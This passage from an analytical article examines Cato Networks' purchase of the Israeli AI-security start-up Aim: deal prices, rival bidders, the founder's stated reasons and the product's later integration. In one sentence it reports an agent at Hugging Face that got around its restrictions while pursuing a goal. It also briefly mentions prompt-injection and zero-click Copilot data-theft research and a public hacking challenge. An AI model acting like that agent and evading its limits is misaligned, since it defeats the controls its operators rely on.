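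The ratio of sale price to money raised also depends on which price is used. Apex had raised $8.6 million, according to Calcalist, so its reported price was about 12 times its funding, much like Aim's. At the price in Tenable's filing, the multiple falls to between five and six. For the same reason, it would be misleading to compare the press estimate for Aim with SentinelOne's recorded price for Prompt Security and conclude that Aim sold for twice as much. On Calcalist's figures alone, Aim sold for more than Prompt Security and Apex and for less than Robust Intelligence and Protect AI.

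The filings also give some idea of what buyers wanted from companies like Aim. A buyer divides the purchase price among the assets it can identify, such as technology and customer relationships, and records most of the rest as goodwill. SentinelOne valued Prompt Security's technology at $20 million and its customer relationships at $1.6 million, about 1% of the price. It expected the technology to last only two years. It recorded $130.4 million as goodwill, which it attributed mainly to the workforce and the expected benefits of combining the businesses. Tenable recorded $41.3 million of the $47.8 million it paid for Apex as goodwill.

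SentinelOne and Tenable, then, paid little for existing customers. Each paid mostly for a team and for what it could sell after adding the team's product to its own. Cato may have valued Aim in much the same way, but we can't check this without Cato's accounts.

### The other bidders

Cato won Aim by offering more than Akamai and Check Point, according to unnamed sources cited by Calcalist. Akamai is an American company that delivers web content and sells security services, and Kramer co-founded Check Point. Calcalist did not report how much either company offered or whether they made formal bids.

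Competition among bidders would help explain a high price for a company with a few dozen employees. But reports of rival bidders also make the seller look good, and Calcalist quoted nobody from Akamai or Check Point. Its sources expected both companies, along with F5 and Cyera, to pursue acquisitions in AI security.

The following year, Akamai did agree to buy an Israeli security company, LayerX, and announced the deal on 14 May 2026. The price was about $205 million for all of LayerX's equity, after expected adjustments (Akamai, 2026). Akamai announced on 2 July that it had completed the purchase.

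LayerX's software overlaps with the part of Aim's product that monitored employees. It runs as a browser extension or as a program on the employee's computer. Akamai now sells it as Workforce Protector. In Akamai's demonstration, the software removes a Social Security number that someone pastes into ChatGPT and redirects a user from an unapproved chatbot to an approved one. It also blocks phishing sites and risky browser extensions.

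The LayerX deal shows that Akamai was willing to spend a substantial sum on controlling employees' use of AI, which makes Calcalist's account more believable. But the deal is weak evidence that Akamai bid for Aim eight months earlier, and no evidence of what Akamai would have paid. LayerX had a broader browser security product, and Akamai may have become interested in the field only after its competitors had bought companies in it.

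## Why Getz said he sold, and what followed at Cato

In a blog post on 3 September 2025, the day Cato announced the purchase, Getz explained why he sold Aim. He wrote that he and Gruss had long believed AI would become a foundation of corporate technology and security, alongside networks, devices, identity, data and the cloud. Many companies had asked about buying Aim, he said, but he felt ready to sell only when he met Kramer. He said he had found at Cato the values he built Aim on. He described Cato as a combination of "an aircraft carrier and a racing boat", and expected the combined company to do Aim's work "better and faster".

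He did not mention the price. Cato's press release also included a statement in which he praised the product but gave no reason for selling.

Getz's belief that AI security is important explains why a buyer would want Aim better than it explains why he would sell. If AI security became as important as cloud security, as his 2024 comparison implied it would, Aim might have been worth far more a few years later. Getz did not say what the shared values were, so they cannot be assessed.

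Getz's claim that Aim would move faster inside Cato is more concrete. Cato was far larger, so it could offer the product to many more customers. Those customers already sent their traffic through Cato's network, so Cato could inspect prompts there and customers would have less to install.

Kramer (2025), in *Securing AI Transformation*, gave this as a main reason for buying Aim. Cato would build Aim's inspection technology into the part of its network that enforces customers' rules, and analyse prompts, responses and the work of agents in real time. He called the purchase "the fastest, most credible path" to protecting his customers, and said he had acted quickly because companies were adopting AI within months. He also credited Aim with "strong win rates" at large companies, presumably meaning that it often won contracts over competitors, but he gave no figures.

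Kramer also argued that companies are safer with a single platform because separate AI security tools leave gaps and are hard to manage. If he was right, Aim would have found it harder to sell its product alone as the market matured. That would have been a good reason to join a platform, but Getz did not mention it.

### Other explanations for the sale

Getz wrote the post for customers who might worry about losing support, employees about to change employers, and investors, whom he thanked. He had no reason to tell them about any doubts he had about Aim's future as a separate company. Even if he was sincere, the post is weak evidence of why he sold.

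The money may have mattered more to Getz than any reason he wrote about. Calcalist's unnamed sources said Cato outbid two other companies. Getz's account could still be true, since he may have liked Kramer best and also received the best offer from him. Nobody has reported whether he would have chosen Cato over a higher bidder.

Getz may also have worried about competition from large vendors. Several had already bought AI security start-ups, and each could add features like Aim's to products its customers already used. A CISO may prefer an adequate feature from an existing supplier to a better product that requires another contract, so a start-up can lose sales without falling behind technically. Care told Zorz that he expected platforms to absorb such products, which fits this explanation, but he said so more than a year after the sale, so it cannot show what Getz expected.

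AI model makers were another possible source of competition. Kramer (2026), in *The godfather of Israeli cybersecurity*, argued that customers should not rely on them to protect AI systems. He cited an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an agent pursuing a goal got around its restrictions. In his view, building a product and securing it are different disciplines, and the team that does one is rarely the best one to do the other.

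Kramer sells the alternative, and EchoLeak supports only part of his case. Aim found the flaw, but Microsoft fixed it. The companies that build agents would also have to do most of the redesign that Gruss favoured. If they succeed, customers will have less need for separate protection against prompt injection, though they will still want to control what their employees type.

### The choice to stay independent

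When Cato bought Aim, Calcalist reported that Noma Security, another Israeli start-up that protects AI applications and agents, planned to remain independent for the time being. Noma had come out of stealth in November 2024 with $32 million, according to Globes' *AI and agent security co Noma raises $100m*, and raised another $100 million in July 2025. It did not disclose its valuation, but sources told Globes it was $400 million.

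Noma still appeared to be independent more than a year later. Noma Security's *Noma Named a Market Shaper in Gartner® Emerging Market Quadrant* (2026), published in September, reports that Gartner recognised the company in an assessment of start-ups that secure AI applications. Noma Security's *Noma Named to Fourth Annual Fortune Cyber 60 List* (2026), published the following month, reports that the company made Fortune's list of venture-backed security companies. This recognition doesn't show whether Noma was profitable or what a buyer would have paid for it.

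Investors were also still backing other independent companies in the field. Zenity (2026), which sells security for AI agents, announced in August that it had raised $125 million in a round led by the investment firm Norwest. SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 was among the new investors.

Noma and Zenity, two other AI security start-ups, stayed independent, but Aim might not have been able to raise as much as they did. By July 2025, Noma had raised $132 million, nearly five times Aim's total. Getz did not say whether he had tried to raise another round.

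Raising more money would also have reduced the founders' stakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a founder owns 20% of a start-up and can sell the whole company for $350 million, receiving $70 million. If the founder instead raises $100 million at a valuation of $400 million, counting the new money, the new investors get a quarter of the company and the founder's stake falls to 15%. The company would then have to sell for about $467 million for the founder to receive the same $70 million, and that sale might be years away or never happen. The risk is probably worth taking if the founder expects the company to be worth billions, but a founder who expects large vendors to copy the product has good reason to sell.

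### What Getz and Kramer promised

Getz made several promises to Aim's customers and partners. Kramer, not Getz, set the date for combining the products.

| Promise | Made by | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Getz would lead AI security at Cato and report to Kramer | Getz | His title in March 2026 fits; his reporting line is not public |
| The whole Aim team would join Cato and keep supporting customers | Getz | Outsiders cannot check this |
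| Customers would get support whatever other technology they used | Getz | Cato sells the product separately; the quality of support is not public |
| Aim's roadmap would continue, and faster than planned | Getz | Cato added products, but Getz did not publish the roadmap |
| Aim would remain available separately in the near term and join Cato's platform by early 2026 | Kramer | Cato launched the combined product in March 2026 |

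On 17 March 2026, Cato Networks (2026) announced the general availability of Cato AI Security, which combined Aim's technology with Cato's platform. That date reasonably fits "early 2026". Later that month, SiliconANGLE's *AI is breaking the old security model, forcing SASE to evolve* (2026) reported that Cato had fully integrated the technology in less than six months. The article was based on an interview with Nimmy Reichenberg, Cato's head of product marketing, in a segment Cato sponsored. Cato launched the product six and a half months after announcing the purchase, so it may have finished the integration before the launch or counted from a date after the announcement.

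It is harder to judge how well Cato combined the products. In its announcement, Cato said customers manage AI security with the same controls and policy engine as the rest of the platform. Marc Crudgington, who runs cybersecurity at Crane Worldwide Logistics, said in the same announcement that AI security "isn't another console or separate enforcement layer", but he is one customer, and Cato chose to quote him. Cato's browser extension failed to send some Copilot prompts for inspection, which suggests that the parts did not always work together.

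In a second announcement two weeks later, on 31 March, Cato Networks (2026) quoted Kramer as calling most security platforms "portfolios in disguise", meaning collections of products that a vendor built or bought separately and then sold under one brand. Cato AI Security began as a product that Cato bought, so the criticism could apply to Cato too unless the integration is as deep as Kramer says.

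The 31 March announcement also confirmed that customers could buy AI Security without Cato's networking services. This supports Getz's promise to serve customers whatever other technology they used, since companies that use a competitor's network can still buy the product. Cato has a commercial reason to keep this option, because these customers may later buy the rest of its platform, but it also has a commercial reason to make the product work best on its own network. Only customers who use a competitor's network could say whether they get the same support.

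Cato did not say in either March announcement what had happened to Aim's existing customers or whether they had to change contracts. It also did not name any of the companies that had endorsed Aim in 2024, so the announcements don't show whether those companies were still customers.

### Did the product develop faster?

The best evidence for Getz's "better and faster" claim is a system that Cato Networks launched on the same day as AI Security. Cato had installed Nvidia graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, at more than 85 of the sites where its network receives customers' traffic. Judging the meaning of a prompt takes far more computing power than searching it for a card number. If the nearest suitable processors are in another company's data centre, every prompt must travel there and back before the employee gets an answer. Cato could now inspect prompts at the sites they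 already passed through.

Aim could hardly have built such a network with the money it had raised. But it could have rented processors from a cloud provider, and Cato did not publish a comparison of the delays between the two. Customers who use the product without Cato's network may benefit less, since their prompts must make an extra trip to reach Cato.

The product also changed direction. In September 2025, Kramer had listed three uses for Aim's technology. At the March launch, Cato left out one of them, the hardening of AI models, and covered agents separately. This may have been the right response to the market, and Getz had been talking about agents since 2024. Without the original roadmap, it is unclear whether Cato sped up Aim's plans or replaced some of them.

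Cato continued to prioritize agents later in the year, launching AgentSense on 17 November (Cato Networks, 2026). Six days later, *This security company is offering $10,000* (Cawley, 2026) reported on a reward for anyone who could hack the company's protection for agents. A public challenge lets outsiders look for attacks that get through, an opportunity that Aim's and Cato's product pages had not offered. It would not show how often the software stops an agent from doing legitimate work.

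Cato also continued Aim's research into other companies' products. In December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking on anything, all found by Cato's own AI laboratory. By then, the menu on Cato's website listed AI security products for employees, applications and agents. It also listed red-teaming, which Aim had offered as part of AI-SPM, but did not list AI-SPM by name.

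In March, Cato Networks identified Getz as its vice president of AI security. That fits his promise to lead the work, but it doesn't show whether he reported to Kramer or still held the job at the end of the year. Getz did not say in his post what Gruss would do at Cato, and Cato did not mention Gruss in either March announcement.

### Sales and ownership after the launch

Cato has not published separate revenue for AI Security. In July 2026 it told the press that demand was high, according to Globes' *Cato Networks annual recurring revenue exceeds $415m* (2026). Cato's total annual recurring revenue had passed $415 million, up 42% in a year, and it had more than 4,800 customers. In its March announcement of separate modules, Cato said that Fortune 500 and Forbes Global 2000 companies used AI Security, but not how many.

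The total is weak evidence of how well Aim's product was selling. Cato's annual growth was 43% in February, before the launch, and 42% in July, so the launch did not visibly speed it up. But Cato had to sell more to keep growing at nearly the same rate from a larger base, and AI Security may have helped. AI Security could also have sold well but been too small to affect the total after four months.

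If Aim's former owners took part of the price in Cato shares, as Calcalist reported, they kept a stake in Cato's success. Cato was still private in September 2026, when employees and existing investors sold about $100 million of their shares, according to Globes' *Cato Networks completes $100m secondary offering* (2026). Cato received none of the money. Hundreds of employees took part, but Globes did not report whether any had come from Aim or how the buyers valued Cato.

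Cato's ownership could still change. In July, sources told Globes that Cato was nearly large enough to consider a stock market listing. Globes also mentioned an earlier report that Cato was looking for a buyer, which Cato had denied. A new owner could decide to stop selling AI Security separately, regardless of what Getz told Aim's customers in 2025.
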